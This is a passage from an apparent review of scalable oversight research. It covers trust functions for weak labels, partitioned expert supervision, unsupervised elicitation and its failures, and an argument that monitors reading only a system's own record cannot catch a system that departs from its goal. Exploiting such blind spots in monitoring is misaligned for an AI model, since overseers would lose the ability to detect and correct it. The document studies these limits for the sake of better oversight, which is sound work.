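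Reserving correct labels for the examples the model was least sure about after the first stage raised accuracy at $257 from 77% to 79%. The confidence loss did not help in this setting, so its large gains with GPT-4 may depend on a much wider gap between supervisor and student.

Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 correct examples were not reliably enough for Llama-3 8B but brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version could do. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten. This would help human oversight, because even expensive labels are affordable in small numbers. But the $0.10 price of each weak label excludes the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model that produced it. Correct labels also can't be bought for cases that nobody can judge.

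### Learning when to trust a weak teacher

Another use for correct labels is to identify which weak labels are right, as TraPO does with verified mathematics answers. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict from the weak teacher's hidden state whether its answer is correct. They learn this *trust function* on one labelled dataset, apply it to unlabelled data and train the student only on the highest-scoring labels. The comparison below uses equally many labels of each kind:

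| Task and student | Teacher's accuracy | Student, random weak labels | Student, trusted weak labels | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

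Trusted weak labels were about as good as correct ones in the first two rows, but random weak labels were nearly as good. The clearest successes are in chess, where about 95% of the labels the filter kept were correct, even though the Qwen teacher solved only 7% of puzzles. When each Qwen student became the teacher of the next larger one, the last student reached 48.2%. The OLMo2 row shows that a good filter doesn't always close the gap.

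Some of the teacher's chess moves that were counted as mistakes were sound. A chess engine often rated the retained move above the official solution, and replacing those moves with the official ones slightly lowered the Qwen student's score, from 44.1% to 43.6%. Here the evidence for overruling the trusted label came from the engine, which was independent of both the teacher and the student.

Trust functions still need many correct labels. In chess, a trust function trained on 100 examples ranked a correct label above a wrong one 76% of the time, compared with 84% for 1,000 examples and 96% for 50,000. The labels can come from a different dataset in the same format, such as another set of multiple-choice questions, but the scores became less reliable when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. The filter also favoured easier puzzles, which recreates the problem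 of seeds that cover only easy cases.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off with a small set of correct labels from the target task. If n of these score above the cut-off and a share r̂ of them turn out to be wrong, the true error rate there is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

r̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

To guarantee an error rate below 10% at 95% confidence, a team would need at least 150 checked examples above the cut-off if all of them were right, and about 600 if 5% were wrong. Trying several cut-offs on the same examples requires a stricter bound. Overseers do not have these checked labels for tasks beyond their ability.

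### Labels that only rule answers out

People may know that an answer is wrong without knowing which one is right. A cardiologist might be sure that a patient has no heart disease but unable to name the illness. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements. Each question has K possible answers, with one expert responsible for each. The team picks an expert at random and asks whether that expert's answer is the right one. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out one wrong answer. If the model avoids the excluded answer on a share q of the "no" questions, its estimated accuracy is

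(K − 1)·q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers and q = 0.9, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. This works because a model that is wrong 30% of the time will, by chance, pick the excluded answer in a third of those cases, or 10% of the time.

A "no" rules out only one answer, so it carries less information than a full label. With K possible answers and accuracy A, one ordinary label is worth 1 + (K − 2)/A "no" replies, which is 3.9 for four answers and 12.4 for ten when A is 0.7. This number is also the per-label ratio in the best combined estimate, so the ratio, usually found by trial and error, here follows from the design of the labelling. A thousand questions with four answers each would produce about 250 "yes" and 750 "no" replies, together worth about 444 ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues also used these estimates as a signal for improving AI systems automatically.

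The method replaces one expert who knows everything with several who each know a part. It requires that the list contain the right answer and that the experts be right about their own fields. If cardiologists share a misconception and wrongly rule out a heart condition, the estimate rewards a model for agreeing with them.

### When the model helps with the labelling

Many proposals for scalable oversight use AI to help people judge answers. Models may criticise the answers, split a hard question into simpler ones or argue against each other. Better help should produce better labels, but labels made with AI help are no longer independent of the model.

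A small calculation shows the cost. Suppose the model is right on 80% of hard yes-or-no questions and a person working alone is right on 70%, with independent errors. Now let the person adopt the model's answer without further thought on a share c of questions:

| Share adopted | Accuracy of the human labels | Model errors that the labels expose | Disagreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 38% |
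| 0.5 | 75% | 35% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The labels improve in each row but become less useful for correcting the model. An audit would show disagreement falling from 38% to 19% to zero while the model stayed the same. Giving such labels more weight mostly gives more weight to the model's own answers. Real assistance can do better than in this example if it helps people notice errors, for instance by pointing to evidence they can check themselves.

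Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that such evidence must come from outside the system's internal record. Suppose two runs of a system leave identical records, but in one of them the system has departed from its goal. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. In their example, the text of a reference in a scientific paper looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, and only a literature search can settle the question. A person who judges a model's work from the model's own summary has the same limitation as these monitors.

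A team can measure how much the assistance shapes its labels by collecting some labels before people see the model's answer. With 200 questions labelled alone and 200 labelled with help, the drop in disagreement from 38% to 19% in the example above would be well beyond sampling error. The unassisted labels could also serve as the audit set, although they would be less accurate than the assisted ones on very hard questions.

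### Training with few or no human labels

If human labels are unreliable on hard cases, developers might use fewer of them. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic, people write a set of principles and a model judges which of two replies follows them better. People then influence training mostly through the principles instead of through labels on single cases. Burns and colleagues note that the method still begins with ordinary training on human preferences.

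Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and removed the human labels altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another:

score = α · Σ log P(label i | item i and all other labels) − (number of contradictions)

The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label the model considers most likely given the others, and resolves any contradictions. Labels contradict each other when they break simple rules, such as that reply A cannot be both better and worse than reply B. The search keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls. Earlier labels can change at any point, which is why even eight wrong starting labels did only moderate harm.

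Models trained on these labels did almost as well as models trained on correct ones, scoring 77.0% against 78.1% at judging mathematical solutions and 90.9% against 92.0% at judging whether answers are true. They scored 68.0% at choosing the more helpful and harmless reply, compared with 65.5% for models trained on human labels. The method reached 80% at guessing from a blog post whether the writer was a man or a woman, compared with 60% for people.

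Wen and colleagues then trained two versions of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 comparisons between replies for the first, and the second used labels from Anthropic's regular human labelling. The trust weight among the preference labels was therefore 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the first was better on chat and safety and the second on mathematics and code. A reward model built for one of Anthropic's commercial models did the scoring. Human preferences probably shaped that reward model, so the comparison may not have been entirely free of human labels.

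*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why this can work. Many rules fit a small set of labels, and the pretrained model's probabilities can be used to choose among them. The paper calls the full pipeline semi-supervised for this reason. In the earlier example of two models that match every seed, this choice would determine whether the resulting model detects unsafe code or code that looks unsafe. The resulting model would detect unsafe code only if that rule were the more likely one under the pretrained model.

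Training a model on its own labels can miss the intended rule. Wen and colleagues tested their method on an invented user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favors mentioning the sun. A few human labels would have revealed the preference.

### Where the unsupervised methods fail

A made-up taste in poems is an extreme case. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of this kind, and classifiers trained on easy labelled examples, on less artificial problems. No method was reliable on any of the three challenges.

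In the first, another feature of the data stood out more than the truth. The accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points when the prompt for a math problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. Nearly every method sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct.

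The second challenge was lopsided data, which matters because dangerous actions are usually rare. The researchers trained classifiers to detect malicious computer commands using a set of examples in which at least 99% were safe. Only one method ranked a malicious sequence above a safe one more than 75% of the time. It had learnt from labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, and never saw the commands in training. It reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Human labels on an easy task can therefore help with a very different one, but a team could not have known beforehand which model this would work for.

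The third challenge mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the mathematics, so a confidence threshold would have accepted both. The method closest to trust weighting, which combined unsupervised training with easy labelled examples, helped only partly.

These results cover prompting and simple classifiers applied to a model's internal states. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, and they replaced Wen and colleagues' search with a less computationally demanding method that had produced labels of similar accuracy elsewhere. Their main warning applies more widely. Unsupervised methods are most attractive where nobody has correct labels, so a failure can go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

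Some of these methods also need a little outside information. An unsupervised classifier may separate true statements from false ones without showing which group is true. The researchers chose the assignment that scored better against correct labels, which amounts to one yes-or-no answer from outside the model.

### What has to come from people

Li and colleagues argue that an outside source of this kind can never disappear from a system meant to serve people. They call it an *anchor*: a point where trusted information or human-authorised standards enter the system. They don't ask people to check everything. Once a team has validated a routine check, a program can carry it out, and the remaining question is how often to check. If each step of a task is right with probability at least p, and the chance of an error-free stretch between checks must be at least τ, the longest stretch allowed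 is

L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

For p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, that is 13 steps. A task of 100 steps then needs eight checks. If each check corrects an existing error with probability 0.99, the chance that any check leaves an error in place is at most about 4%. These figures assume that the checker can recognise an error, which is in doubt when the model is stronger than its overseers.

Their case for human judgement is more about who may set and change the goal than about who labels the examples. It follows largely from what it means for a system to serve human purposes, so no experiment on labels could refute it, and it doesn't imply any particular trust weight. Makrehchi gives a more practical version of the argument, describing generative models as "label amplifiers" that extend a small core of human labels but cannot specify the task themselves.

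Supporters of unsupervised elicitation accept much of this. Wen and colleagues expect people to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended. The remaining disagreement is over whether that check needs human labels on hard cases, and whether people could provide those labels.

Experimenters can study part of the question with *sandwiching*, in which non-experts supervise a model on tasks that experts can judge. If the experts' labels stay hidden during training, experimenters can use them to test whether the model did what was wanted on cases its supervisors could not check. Burns and colleagues similarly held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks while they developed their methods. For tasks that no expert can judge, a team would have to assume that the methods that worked on tasks experts can judge still work.
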